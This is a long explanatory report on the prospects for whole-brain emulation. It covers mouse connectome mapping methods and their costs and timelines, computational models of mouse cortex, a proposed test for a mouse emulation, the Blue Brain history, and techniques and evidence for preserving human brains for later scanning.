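Wellcome's figures also imply that a person-year of proofreading costs between $70,000 and $210,000. At those rates, 3,600 person-years would cost $250–760 million. At $10 an hour, the wage Zanichelli and colleagues use for outsourced proofreaders, the same work would cost only about $65 million. Outsourcing could therefore reduce the cost as much as another big improvement in the software.

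### Barcodes made of protein

E11 Bio wants to make neurons easier to tell apart before anyone traces them. Its method, PRISM, uses harmless viruses to carry the genes for 18 marker proteins into the brain. Each neuron receives a random combination of the genes and fills with the proteins they encode. Technicians expand the tissue about fivefold and stain it in several rounds, using antibodies that each stick to one marker. The combination of markers in a fragment of a neuron is its barcode. If two fragments on either side of a damaged slice have the same barcode, they probably belong to the same neuron, even though software can't follow the axon across the gap.

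*E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing* (Payne, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot study of about 10 million cubic micrometres, or a hundredth of a cubic millimetre, of mouse hippocampus. Automatic tracing was eight times as accurate as with a single colour, and the barcodes reconnected fragments across gaps of hundreds of micrometres.

Eighteen markers that are each either present or absent give 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible barcodes. Even if 70 million neurons were divided equally among them, about 267 would share each barcode. This needn't be a serious problem, since two neurons with the same barcode will usually be far apart, and software can use their positions to distinguish them.

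Delivery is harder because the viruses have to reach nearly every neuron, in similar amounts, and the proteins have to spread to the ends of each neuron's branches. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a virus that reaches 5–20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. On present evidence, PRISM could therefore help with a minority of the neurons in a whole brain, and those without a barcode would still have to be traced by their shape.

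### Tracing every neuron with an ordinary microscope

Barcodes identify only the neurons that carry them, but a connectome has to include every neuron. LICONN, which the Institute of Science and Technology Austria developed with Google, makes all of them visible. Technicians expand the tissue about 16-fold and apply a dye that binds to protein in general. Cell outlines and synapses then look much as they do under an electron microscope, and the same software can trace them. Google Research's *A new light on neural connections* calls LICONN the first light-microscope method to map all the neurons and connections in a block of mouse brain.

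The block measured about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and a standard microscope imaged it in 6.5 hours. After proofreading, the reconstruction was about as accurate as the best electron microscope maps. LICONN can also label particular molecules in the same tissue, and the team used this to mark excitatory and inhibitory synapses, as well as gap junctions, which electron microscopes usually miss. Inferring function from structure requires labels like these, so a slower LICONN map might be more useful to the builders of an emulation than a faster map without them.

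At the speed of that experiment, one microscope would need about 330 years to image a whole mouse brain. A laboratory could do it in five years with 67 such microscopes running day and night. They are far cheaper than electron microscopes, which cost up to $10 million each. Faster light microscopes exist, but they don't yet reach the required resolution.

The tissue may be the bigger difficulty. Expanding every side 16-fold increases the volume 4,096-fold, so a mouse brain of less than half a millilitre would become 1.8 litres of soft gel. Technicians would have to cut the brain into pieces before expanding it, then match up thousands of axons at every cut. A grant listed by HigherGov, a database of US government awards, is paying for a test of whether pieces larger than a cubic millimetre, about ten times the current limit, can survive the expansion.

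How much combining the three methods would help depends on how much their benefits overlap. Suppose PATHFINDER removes nine-tenths of the errors and barcodes remove seven-eighths. If the methods catch errors independently, 1/10 × 1/8 = 1/80 of the errors remain. If they mostly catch the same errors, close to a tenth remain. The published tests can't show which is the case, because each used a different preparation: PATHFINDER used electron microscope images, PRISM used tissue expanded fivefold, and LICONN used tissue expanded 16-fold without barcodes.

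### BRAIN CONNECTS and its funding

The main public programme is BRAIN CONNECTS, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) launched in 2023 with $150 million for 11 projects over five years. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and, by 2033, to build the infrastructure for a complete wiring diagram. The 2033 target is for the infrastructure, not the diagram itself.

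A thirtieth of the brain is about 15 cubic millimetres. Two projects account for most of the planned scanning. A Harvard-led team plans to map 10 cubic millimetres around the hippocampus, and HigherGov's *Brain Connects* quotes the team as saying that the whole brain is 50 times larger. The Allen Institute plans to use two 91-beam microscopes to image up to another 10 cubic millimetres, along a loop that links the cortex with deeper regions. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that imaging the whole brain at that pace would take 40 to 50 such microscopes, at least double Wellcome's number.

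In 2025 the Trump administration cancelled two of the programme's grants, worth more than $4 million together, as part of wider cuts at Harvard, according to The Transmitter's *Multisite connectome teams lose federal funding as result of Harvard cuts*. They are probably the awards of $3.7 million and $1.1 million listed in ConductScience's *Jeff W Lichtman*. That same year, Zanichelli and colleagues found that the hippocampus work seemed to be continuing without NIH support.

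NIH still supports the field. Its BRAIN Initiative, which includes CONNECTS, has reissued a call for mapping technologies, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027. The initiative still describes CONNECTS as an anticipated ten-year programme. Granted AI reports that the initiative's funding from one dedicated law more than doubled in 2026, to $195 million, but that neuroscience awards fell by 37% in 2025.

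However, the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *Inventing the Future* (2025) does not include a whole-mouse map in its list of ten-year deliverables. It presents CONNECTS mainly as a database for combining maps from different scales and species. If NIH intended to pay for a whole mouse connectome by the mid-2030s, it would probably have listed one.

In 2024 Wellcome funded a newer British effort at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology in Cambridge, one of the laboratories that produced the male fly map. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a plan to start with the first vertebrate connectomes and go on to the mouse. Google is also working on part of the mouse brain, though Januszewski and Jain said in September 2026 that the male fly's was still the largest brain map by number of neurons.

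### Five years or fifteen?

Schons believes the three new methods could lead to a full mouse map in about five years for $100 million. In 2023, Wellcome recommended that funders treat such a map as a goal for the next 10 to 15 years, which would mean 2033 to 2038. Asimov Press' *Barcoding Brains* cites Wellcome for a projection of about 15 years and $10 billion. In April 2026, Januszewski, one of PATHFINDER's developers, and Rieger wrote that reconstructing entire mammalian brains "remains far out of reach".

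The $100 million figure looks too low for a first map. It would pay for 3,600 person-years of proofreading at only about $28,000 per person-year, with nothing left for microscopes. Elsewhere in the same essay, Schons puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions and only later ones in the tens of millions, assuming proofreading becomes almost fully automatic. That assumption is reasonable given PATHFINDER's results, so the low hundreds of millions is the better figure for planning.

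Five years is a believable estimate for the imaging alone, once the microscopes are running and someone has shown that a whole brain can be stained and cut. The first pieces of 10 cubic millimetres are not due until 2028. If a whole-brain scan started in 2029 and took five years, it would end in late 2033. Proofreading could overlap with most of the scan, but the last images would have to be proofread after it ended. The mid-2030s is therefore about the earliest that the present programmes could lead to a map, and only if a funder commits the money within the next two years or so.

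### How errors in long axons spoil the map

An axon that crosses the brain passes through a huge number of images. At 20 nanometres a slice, a single millimetre of axon appears in 50,000 of them, and the tracing has to be right in every one. If errors fall at random, the chance that software traces an axon of length L without a mistake is

P = e^(−rL)

where r is the number of errors per millimetre. Suppose the software makes one error per 10 millimetres, so r is 0.1. It would trace 90% of 1-millimetre axons perfectly, but only 37% of 10-millimetre axons and fewer than 1% of 50-millimetre ones. To get 90% of the 50-millimetre axons right, it could make only one error in about 475 millimetres.

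A break in a traced axon loses only a few synapses if it is near the tip, but can lose thousands if it is near the cell body. A false join is worse for a modeller because it adds connections that don't exist. For example, if the software fuses a neuron in the visual cortex with one that controls movement, the model will contain a direct route from sight to muscle.

The usual measure of progress can hide these problems. *Autoproof* (2025) explains that teams often report connectivity completeness, the share of synapses that belong to neurons reconstructed well enough to identify. Most synapses could meet that standard because their neurons have good local branches, even if the long branches to other regions were missing. The map would then be reliable within each region but would be a poor guide to how regions work together.

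As with the fish map, the team should retrace a random sample of connections, but a mouse map also needs a separate score for long-range connections. Before slicing the brain, the team could fill a few hundred neurons with fluorescent dye and trace them from end to end with a light microscope. The team would keep these tracings from the proofreaders, then check how much of each axon appears in the finished map and how many false branches were added.

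This is also why mapping a thirtieth of a brain is only partial preparation for mapping a whole one. It tests the staining, microscopes and software on a useful scale, but the longest axons extend beyond the block, so it doesn't test the worst problems they cause. Combining 30 such blocks from 30 mice wouldn't complete the map either, because an axon cut off at the edge of one mouse's block has no continuation in the next mouse.

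### What needs the map and what doesn't

A whole-mouse emulation can't be built without this map. A human brain could physically be scanned without it, but a team should stain, cut and trace a whole mouse brain before starting on a human brain, which is 3,000 times larger.

Much other work can proceed without a whole-brain mouse map, including the fish and fly projects and research on preserving human brains. Modellers can already work on the MICrONS block. Researchers learning to infer function from structure need many small pieces of tissue with matching recordings, and Wellcome recommends mapping such pieces alongside the whole brain. The map would also be useful for research on brain disease, so a funder might pay for it even if the fly emulation failed.

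Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s. If building and testing it takes four years, as in the earlier invented example, the map has to be ready by the end of 2035. A map finished in 2033 would leave two years to spare. One finished in 2038, at the late end of Wellcome's range, would delay the emulation to 2042. If inference finished even later than the map, inference would determine the emulation's date instead.

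Money can shorten some delays more easily than others. A project with 3,600 person-years of proofreading left could finish it in three years with 1,200 people, or in 18 months with 2,400, if it could train them. A failure in the tissue causes a longer delay. If a team discovers in the fourth year of scanning that the stain never reached the centre of the brain, it has to start again with another mouse. A cheap precaution would be to stain and check several whole brains before slicing any for the real scan.

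## Building and testing a mouse emulation

To build a mouse emulation, a team will need the whole-brain map, a working method for inferring what each neuron does, recordings to check the result against, and a simulated body for the brain to control.

A map of the mouse brain stops at the neck, so it leaves out the spinal cord neurons that turn a command to walk into leg movements. The fly projects have already faced this problem in connecting a brain to a body. Zanichelli and colleagues put the number of neurons in the spinal cord at about 8 million. The builders could map the cord too, which would add about 11% to the neuron count, or train a controller to replace it. If they train a controller, a lifelike walk will be only weak evidence that the emulated brain is accurate.

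Recordings are plentiful, but they come from many different animals. In the largest survey, the International Brain Laboratory recorded from 267 brain areas using 547 electrode probe insertions in 115 mice. The mice were turning a wheel in response to a striped pattern on a screen. Combined recordings like these show what is typical of each area, which suits a generic emulation, but not how one whole brain behaves at one moment.

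### Models of the visual cortex

The Allen Institute's best-known model covers a column of about 230,000 neurons in the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. About 52,000 neurons in the middle have realistic branches and ion channels, and 179,000 point neurons surround them so that the detailed ones don't sit at an artificial edge. Arkhipov, Billeh and colleagues (2020) describe a second version made only of point neurons in an abstract for the *29th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting*.

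The model can take any film as input, because a separate module converts the picture into the spikes that would arrive from the thalamus. The team tested it with moving stripes and compared its neurons' firing rates, and their tuning to particular angles and directions, with electrode recordings from mice. Experiments elsewhere later confirmed some of the model's predictions about the wiring. But in 2023 another study found that the pattern of electric currents across the model's layers didn't match real recordings. The researchers had to change connection strengths and add feedback from other areas to improve the match.

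Much of the tuning was done by hand. In *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026) automated it for a newer model of the same area, with about 67,000 point neurons of 19 types. They drew the connections at random, using probabilities measured in electron microscope maps, then used a training program to adjust the connection strengths until the model's neurons fired like those of real mice watching stripes. Training took six and a half hours on one chip. The trained model also did fairly well on photographs, which were not used in training. Its similarity score for the size of the responses rose from 0.24 before training to 0.65 after.

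The team then removed the requirement that synapse strengths follow the spread measured in real tissue, and trained the model again. It matched the recorded activity about as well as before (the two versions scored 0.70 and 0.73 on peak firing rates), but its wiring rules were different. In one version, upper-layer excitatory neurons had stronger synapses onto neurons that preferred the same direction of motion, but the other version lacked this rule. A model can therefore pass an activity test even if its synapses are wrong, and a mouse emulation will have far more synapses where errors could occur.

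### A whole cortex on Fugaku

The largest detailed model is a simulation of the whole mouse cortex, which Japanese researchers and the Allen Institute ran on the Fugaku supercomputer in 2025. *One of World's Most Detailed Virtual Brain Simulations* (University of Electro-Communications, 2025) gives its size as almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions. Each simulated neuron has hundreds of compartments, each with its own voltage. One second of brain activity took up to 32 seconds to compute, which is fast for a model this detailed.

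The simulation was a test of computing, and the team presented it as one. Its wiring comes from databases of cell types and of the routes between regions, because no synapse-level map of the cortex exists. The Allen Institute's published animation shows the cortex at rest. Anton Arkhipov, who led the American side, told GeekWire that the model has no plasticity, no neuromodulators and no very detailed sensory input, and that a simulation can run successfully and still be incomplete or wrong.

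### Predicting the cortex without copying it

The most accurate predictions of mouse visual activity come from models that contain no mouse wiring. Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, trained an artificial network on more than 900 minutes of recordings from eight mice watching videos. The network's shared core turns the video, the mouse's eye position and its running speed into visual features. For each recorded neuron, a final step combines some of those features into a predicted response.

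The score is a correlation, corrected for noise:

CC_norm = CC / CC_max

The network's score is CC divided by CC_max. CC is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity, and CC_max is an estimate of the correlation a perfect model would reach, given that neurons don't respond identically each time they get the same stimulus. If noise limits a perfect model to 0.5 and the network reaches 0.35, it scores 0.7. For the MICrONS mouse, which later had a cubic millimetre of its cortex mapped, the median scores were between 0.58 and 0.76 across recording sessions. The network also predicted responses to moving dots and noise patterns after training only on natural videos.

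This result is impressive, but the network is still a simulation, because its signals run from the core to each predicted neuron and never back. Silencing one of those neurons deletes one output and leaves every other prediction unchanged. In a mouse, it would change the input to all the neuron's partners. We therefore can't use the intervention test on the network, however well it predicts activity.

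Studies of what happens inside such networks support the same conclusion. *Manifolds and Modules* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2025) examined the network of Wang and colleagues and found an early group of units that responded strongly to almost everything. The retina has no such group, which was an artefact of how the software handles the edges of an image. *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (Lima, Beyeler and colleagues, 2026) compared eight related models of visual cortex. Two of them predicted neural activity almost equally well (0.527 and 0.533), but a simple decoder read the angle of a striped pattern with 78% accuracy from one and 61% from the other.

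Predictive models could still help researchers build an emulation. Once a mouse's brain has been sliced, nobody can show it another film, but a network trained on its recordings can estimate how it would have responded. More recordings would improve those estimates. *OmniMouse* (2026) reports that accuracy keeps rising with more data, whereas making the model bigger soon stops helping.

| Model | Neurons | Where the connections come from | What it has matched |
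|---|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, 2020 | 230,000 | Statistics from many experiments | Firing rates and preferences for moving stripes |
| Allen Institute, 2026 | 67,000 | Statistics from electron microscope maps, then training | The same, plus responses to photographs |
| Fugaku, 2025 | nearly 10 million | Databases of cell types and long-range routes | Mainly a demonstration of computing speed |
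| Wang and colleagues, 2025 | 66,000 in the main training set | None | Responses to new videos and patterns |

### Twenty chips would be enough

Schons estimates that a whole mouse brain emulated with the simplest neuron models would run on about 20 GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. Memory is the tighter limit, because 70 million neurons at 15 to 30 kilobytes each need 1 to 2 terabytes, and the 2025 chip that Zanichelli and colleagues use as their example holds 288 gigabytes. Eight of those chips could hold the emulation, and the rest of the 20 leave room for spike traffic between chips.

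Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the required processing speed at about 0.1 petaflops (a petaflops is a million billion operations a second), while Schons gives 5 to 10 in a footnote. The lower figure fits Schons's own estimate of one to ten million operations a second per neuron, which comes to 0.07 to 0.7 petaflops for a mouse. Even 10 petaflops is only a fortieth of Fugaku's speed.

Hardware has long been ahead of the biology. *Digital Twin Brain* (2023) lists a cortical model with 8 million neurons, about as many as a mouse's cortex has, that ran on IBM's BlueGene/L, a supercomputer from the 2000s. *CerebroSim* (September 2026) describes a simulator for 100 trillion synapses, nearly 4,000 times as many as in the Fugaku run. A mouse emulation that has to learn will need more memory, because it must store changing values for every synapse, and detailed neurons would need far more memory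 and computing power. Neither requirement is likely to determine when a mouse is first emulated, because a team with the right parameters for the model could find a machine to run it.

### What the emulation should have to pass

The acceptance test below is a proposal, and its pass marks are open to argument.

Testing has to begin before the brain is mapped. The team should record neural activity in the mouse before slicing its brain, as the MICrONS researchers did, because this is the only way to compare the emulation with the original neuron by neuron. Recording a million neurons would cover 1.4% of the brain. The builders may fit their model to recordings from the visual and motor areas, but someone else should withhold the recordings from the touch and hearing areas, because the fairest test is how well the model predicts the activity of neurons whose recordings the builders have never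 seen.

The microscope cannot reach deep regions, so the emulation has to be compared there with electrode recordings from other mice. The builders could withhold every recording from a fifth of the 267 surveyed areas, or about 53, for testing. Because no emulation will match a different mouse exactly, a sensible pass mark is that it differs from the mice in the withheld recordings no more than those mice differ from one another.

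An independent laboratory would choose 200 experiments for the intervention test after the builders have frozen the model. In each, light switches one cell type on or off in one region, and the builders predict how nearby neurons and the mouse will respond. Experimenters have already used light to find neurons that affect drinking, walking, parental care and attacks on intruders, so there are many possible targets. About half of the experiments should have no effect, so that always predicting no effect scores only about 50%. With 200 experiments, a score of 80% would have a margin of error of about 6 points.

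One good candidate for a test comes from the model of Ito and colleagues. Silencing the inhibitory neurons with the strongest outputs, about 1% of the model's cells, increased firing across the network and made its preference for particular angles less sharp. Silencing those with the weakest outputs made some excitatory neurons fire less, although one would expect removing inhibition to make them fire more. Both results should be the same in an emulation and a living mouse.

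The behaviour test should start with things a mouse does untaught, such as grooming, exploring and building a nest, and go on to learning:

| Time allowed | What a real mouse learns | What the emulation must show |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes | To stop startling at a harmless noise | The same decline, and recovery after a rest |
| One day | To freeze in a box where it got a shock the day before | Freezing in that box but not in a different one |
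| Several weeks | To turn a wheel towards a pattern for a reward | A learning curve within the range of real mice |
| Two months | To keep the wheel skill without practice | Similar forgetting, and faster relearning |

The second row can also include an intervention. Researchers have reactivated the hippocampal neurons that were active during a fearful experience and produced the brain activity seen in natural recall. If the emulation stores memories as a mouse does, switching on the corresponding neurons should make it freeze in a harmless box.

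### Why learning over days is hardest to check

Small errors in the rules of plasticity are hard to detect in a short test. Suppose synapses that should stay stable grow 2% stronger each day. After an hour, the error is 0.08%, far too small to notice. After 30 days, the synapses are 81% too strong (1.02³⁰ ≈ 1.81), and the emulated mouse may well be having seizures. Real brains have processes that hold activity steady over days, and the builders would have to model these accurately too.

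Each attempt also takes a long time. At the speed of the Fugaku run, 30 days of a mouse's life would take 960 days to compute. A simpler model running in real time would still take 30 days, so ten rounds of corrections would take 300 days. The builders could test many emulated mice at once by running copies in parallel, but they couldn't correct an error until it appeared.

Researchers also have little data from real mice to compare the result with. Glass windows in the skull stay usable for at least 11 weeks, so researchers can return to the same neurons, but the MICrONS team filmed for less than 20 hours over six days. Nobody can follow all the synapses that change between sessions. Even genetically identical mice differ in anxiety and curiosity, so a learning curve from one emulation has to be judged against those of dozens of animals. An emulation tested for ten minutes can leave out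 hunger, but an emulated mouse that lives for a month has to eat, sleep and get bored, because all three affect what it learns.

Passing the short tests would mean that the map and the inference work, but only the learning tests would show that the emulation can keep behaving like a mouse as it learns.

### Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project

Two European projects have already tried to start with mammals. The Blue Brain Project began in Switzerland in 2005 under the neuroscientist Henry Markram, who said in a 2009 talk that a human brain could be built within ten years. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which Markram helped to found, with a planned budget of about €1 billion over ten years. By then, nobody had emulated a worm or a fly, or mapped the wiring of any mammal's brain.

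Blue Brain's most important recent model, released in 2024, covers part of a young rat's cortex and has 4.2 million detailed neurons and 14.2 billion synapses. The team placed computer-generated neurons in a virtual block of tissue, connected them where their branches came close together, and pruned the connections until their density matched measurements. The model reproduced some recorded activity and the results of some experiments in which researchers silenced neurons with light. However, one of the main tests used signals from the whiskers, which the modelled part of the cortex doesn't specialise in.

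According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the neuroscientist Yves Frégnac objected that this method yields a brain "realistically connected in the statistical sense" rather than one anybody has mapped. They add that quite different settings can produce similar activity, so a good match doesn't prove that the mechanism is right. The later experiment by Ito and colleagues supports this, because two sets of synapses fitted the same recordings.

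The Human Brain Project ran into trouble sooner. In 2014 hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter attacking its narrow aims and its management, and Markram lost control of it the following year. Its leaders had long since turned to other goals when it ended in 2023, after spending roughly €600 million, without producing the simulated human brain Markram had described. The project left a detailed atlas of the human brain, a shared computing platform called EBRAINS, two brain-inspired computers, and personalised models that may help surgeons plan operations for epilepsy.

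Blue Brain's defenders point to these products, which are real. Zanichelli and colleagues also credit the project's methods for combining data with having substantially influenced later mouse models. These results may justify the project's funding, but they would have disappointed a funder who paid for the emulation its founder promised.

The effect on later funding is hard to isolate. EBRAINS received a further €38 million in European funding for 2024 to 2026, but that was for research infrastructure rather than another attempt at a whole brain. The episode also can't be the only reason current plans start with small animals, since the 2008 roadmap already went from a worm to a human.

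Skipping the fly does not fully explain why Blue Brain failed, since even a perfect fly emulation would not have supplied the missing map of a rat's cortex. But it might have shown which missing measurements mattered most, for perhaps a tenth of the money. For example, the fly model was wrong about the neuron Usnea, whose main signal may not travel through synapses, and this kind of error is cheap to learn from in a fly.

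### If the mouse is late

A convincing mouse emulation is expected to persuade funders to provide the tens of billions of dollars that a human emulation would cost. If they wait for it, almost every year of delay to the mouse emulation will delay the human one by a year.

Suppose, again with invented durations, that the mouse emulation passes its tests in year 12, scanning and reconstructing a human brain then takes 8 years, and building and testing the human emulation takes another 4. The human emulation is finished in year 24. If the mouse emulation passes 3 years late, the human emulation is finished in year 27.

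The only way to absorb much of the delay is to accept the risk of starting the human scan before the mouse emulation has passed its tests. If the scan starts in year 8, it ends in year 16, and the human emulation is due in year 20.

| Mouse passes in | Human finish if the scan waits | Human finish if the scan starts in year 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Year 12 | Year 24 | Year 20 |
| Year 15 | Year 27 | Year 20 |
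| Year 18 | Year 30 | Year 22 |

Starting the human scan early saves time only if the scan is usable. If researchers learn from the mouse work in year 15 that every synapse needs a label nobody applied, they may have to repeat seven years of human scanning, at many times the cost of redoing a mouse map. A funder could limit the loss by paying early for microscopes and storage, which any later scan could use, and delaying the human scan until the mouse emulation has passed at least its short tests.

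The funder faces a similar choice with the learning tests. If the tests take two years and the funder waits for the results before releasing the scanning money, they add two years to the critical path, even if the emulation passes on the first attempt. Releasing the money after the short tests would avoid this delay, because the learning tests could run during the human scan. The risk is that the emulated mouse later fails to learn because its scan missed a molecule that controls plasticity, and by then the human scan may have missed it too.

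## Preserving a human brain well enough to scan

A human brain may have to be stored for decades before anyone can scan it. To be useful for an emulation, it has to keep its synapses, the thin axons that lead to them, and the molecules that a scan will need to label, such as receptors and ion channels. Researchers call a brain traceable if someone can follow each synapse in the images back to the neurons it joins. Several groups are already working on preserving brains this well.

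### What happens when the heart stops

The fastest way to get a preservative to every part of the brain is through the blood vessels. A chemical that soaks in from the surface takes weeks or months to reach the middle of a human brain, and by then the cells there have decayed.

The vessels begin to fail within minutes, as McKenzie, de Wolf and colleagues (2026) explain in *Overcoming Perfusion Impairment in the Ischemic Brain*. Red blood cells clump together. Cells around the capillaries run out of energy, take in water and swell, which squeezes the capillaries shut. Muscle cells in the vessel walls contract. Eventually the walls leak, and fluid pumped into the brain floods the surrounding tissue instead of flowing on through the vessels.

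In one mouse study, the muscular rings at the entrances to capillaries narrowed from about 5 micrometres to 4 within minutes, and to 1.5 over the next 25 minutes. Resistance to flow in a smooth tube is inversely proportional to the fourth power of its diameter, so narrowing from 5 micrometres to 4 multiplies the resistance by 2.4, and narrowing from 5 to 1.5 multiplies it by more than 120.

A pump can partly make up for this with higher pressure. *How Long Is the Brain Perfusable After Global Ischemia?* (Kalfus, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a rabbit experiment in which a pressure of 22 mmHg refilled 95% of the brain after 5 minutes without blood flow. Refilling the whole brain took more than 50 mmHg after 10 minutes without flow and more than 103 mmHg after 30 minutes. But once the vessel walls leak badly, extra pressure mostly makes the brain swell.

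### Aldehyde-stabilized cryopreservation

Neuroscientists have long preserved animal brains by pumping in aldehydes, chemicals that bind proteins to one another and hold everything in place, but they had no proven way to keep such a brain intact for a century. Cryonics organisations, which store the dead at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them, could keep a brain cold indefinitely, but the antifreeze they pumped in first drew out water and shrank the tissue.

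In 2015 Aurelia Song, who then published as Robert McIntyre, and Gregory Fahy combined the two approaches at the company 21st Century Medicine. Their method has four steps:

1. *Flush out the blood.* A pump connected to the arteries washes the vessels clear, so that blood cells don't block them.
2. *Fix the tissue.* The pump then delivers glutaraldehyde, which links neighbouring proteins into a mesh. This kills any cells that are still alive, but it also stops their structure from decaying.
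3. *Add antifreeze.* Over several hours, the pump raises the concentration of ethylene glycol to 65%. The tissue can tolerate this slow increase because it is already fixed.
4. *Cool the brain to a glass.* At about −135°C, the fluid is solid but has formed no ice crystals, which would have torn the cells.

The third step was the hardest to develop. The lining of the brain's blood vessels holds back antifreeze, so the tissue shrinks even if the pump runs very slowly. Song (2026), in *Independent verification by the Brain Preservation Foundation*, recalls that perfecting the method in rabbits took about nine months and adapting it to pigs took one day.

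### How the judges awarded the prizes

Ken Hayworth, a neuroscientist now at Janelia, started the Brain Preservation Foundation in 2010 and raised $100,000 for a prize. Cryonics researchers had been publishing single images of shrunken tissue, and nobody could tell from these whether the wiring was traceable. The prize rules required a brain with traceable wiring, stored in a way that would very likely keep it intact for at least 100 years.

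Hayworth watched for three days while Song preserved, cooled and rewarmed the brains of a rabbit and a pig, and put tamper-proof stickers on the samples whenever he had to leave them. He then imaged the samples himself at Janelia, at 8 and 16 nanometres, with a microscope that shaves off a thin layer between pictures to build a three-dimensional view. He and Sebastian Seung traced neurons through the images and agreed that the method had passed. The rabbit brain won the small-mammal prize in February 2016 (The Register, *Boffins freeze brains, then thaw them*, 2016). The pig brain won the large-mammal prize in 2018. Fight Aging!'s *Large Mammal Brain Preservation Prize Won Using a Method of Vitrifixation* describes that prize as requiring preserved connections across the entire brain.

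The judges had to infer the state of the entire brain from small samples. According to the Brain Preservation Foundation's *Aldehyde Stabilized Cryopreserved Pig Brain Evaluation Images*, they used one pseudo-randomly chosen location in each of four slices, plus several other regions that looked similar. If a share f of a brain is badly preserved, the chance that n random samples all miss the damage is

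(1 − f)ⁿ

If a tenth of the brain were damaged, there would be a 66% chance that four random samples all missed the damage. A judge would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of catching it, and 299 if the damage affected only 1% of the brain. The prize images are good evidence that the method can preserve a large brain well, but they can't establish Song's stronger claim of "every synapse intact".

### Storing a brain more cheaply, or without fixing it

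The simplest alternative is to leave a fixed brain in fluid, at room temperature or in a refrigerator. Garrood, Keberle and colleagues note in *Cryopreservation of aldehyde-fixed whole brains* (2026) that this preserves the shapes of cells for years or decades, but that antibodies gradually lose the ability to bind to some proteins. As a compromise, they tested soaking a fixed human brain in ethylene glycol and sugar, then storing it in an ordinary freezer at −20°C.

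Soaking doesn't depend on working blood vessels, which makes it attractive for brains that arrive late, but it is slow. CT scans showed that the antifreeze took about nine months to spread evenly through a human brain and moved most slowly through white matter, where the long axons run. When the team hurried the process in small samples of dog brain, ice left holes up to 10 micrometres wide in the white matter. A slower schedule avoided them. The team has not yet examined any of the human brains under an electron microscope.

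Other researchers want to skip fixation because it alters the brain's molecules. This can work in thin tissue. *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024) cites slices of rat hippocampus that were almost as good as untreated slices after being cooled to a glass-like solid. Results are worse for whole brains. In early 2026, Fahy released a preprint on rabbit brains filled with an antifreeze called M22. According to the abstract reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, the brains had no visible ice but shrank enough to "distort and obscure neuroanatomical detail".

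The same preprint describes samples from a human brain in which the cells and synapses were dehydrated but mostly intact. This was a realistic case, since the man had been short of oxygen for two days before he died and the pumping began three hours after death, as *Honey, I shrunk the brain*, a critical reading of the preprint, points out. Partly diluting the antifreeze restored the normal shape of the main cortical cells, so the shrinkage may be partly reversible, but tracing the wiring requires much better preservation than recognising cells does.

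Sparks Brain Preservation, a nonprofit provider, considers chemical fixation its best method for preserving structure. According to its *Services* page, it charges $45,000 for fixation and offers liquid nitrogen in some cases where fixation isn't possible.

### How long after death is too long?

In the prize experiments, the pumps started while the heart was still beating. A service for people has to start after death, so Song founded a company, Nectome, and spent years adapting the method. Song had hoped the procedure could start within two hours of death, which would have allowed a team to wait at a hospice for a natural death. Experiments on rats suggested that it has to start within 12 minutes.

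The main result for large animals came in March 2026, in Song, LaVergne and Wróbel's *Ultrastructural preservation of a whole large mammal brain*. They report that they preserved pig brains after cardiac arrest and that flushing has to begin within about 14 minutes.

| Brain | Delay after the heart stopped | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rabbit and pig, prize experiments | None | Traceable in every sample |
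| Rat, with an outside witness | 5 minutes | Judged traceable |
| Pig, 2026 | 13.8 minutes | Judged traceable |
| Two pigs, 2026 | 18.3 and 22.8 minutes | Failed |
| Man with the nerve disease ALS | About 90 minutes | Not traceable, and some regions received no fixative |
| Donor after assisted dying | 20 hours | Synapses visible, but tissue full of holes |

The 14-minute figure therefore rests on one success and two failures. If all pigs were alike, the true limit would be between 13.8 and 18.3 minutes, but three animals are too few to show how much individuals vary. Kalfus and colleagues reviewed 60 studies and found no consistent sharp threshold. Fluid flows less well through the brain as the delay grows, and nobody has replicated a method that gets fluid to nearly all of the brain in nearly every case after any delay. Several of these reviewers work for preservation providers, including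 Nectome, so they had no obvious motive to make the evidence look weak.

In the post-mortem pig work, some white matter was poorly preserved, especially in the border zones between the territories of the main arteries. White matter damage is particularly serious because it cuts the axons that link distant regions.

The results from human donors are much worse. In *Mechanical perfusion in brain banking* (2025), Garrood, Keberle and colleagues pumped fixative into the brains of 77 donors. They found that longer delays gave poorer results and that the results differed greatly between regions of the same brain. Song calls the brain of the man with ALS the best-preserved whole human brain Nectome has seen, but Hayworth looked at the images and did not think they were traceable.

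This milestone needs a stricter test than any of these brains has passed. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025) asks when researchers will demonstrate whole-brain synaptic connectivity in "multiple donated human brains". Its standard for animals is continuous tracing in regions sampled throughout the brain. Applying that standard to multiple human brains would be a sensible test for this milestone, provided that the samples include plenty of white matter.

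### Will it keep?

Nectome stores brains at about −32°C, where the antifreeze stays liquid, because this is cheaper than keeping them in a glassy state. Future Timeline's *Brain cryopreservation takes a notable step forward* (2026) reports the company's estimate that key molecules might degrade by only 0.1% in roughly 6,000 years. The estimate is a projection from chemistry that nobody has tested.

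The witnessed rat experiment included a short durability test. Song kept half of the brain at −32°C and the other half in an oven at 60°C for 12 hours. Andrew Critch, who was assessing Nectome for a possible investment, chose slices with a random number generator and had an independent laboratory image them. After consulting several neuroscientists, he judged both halves excellent.

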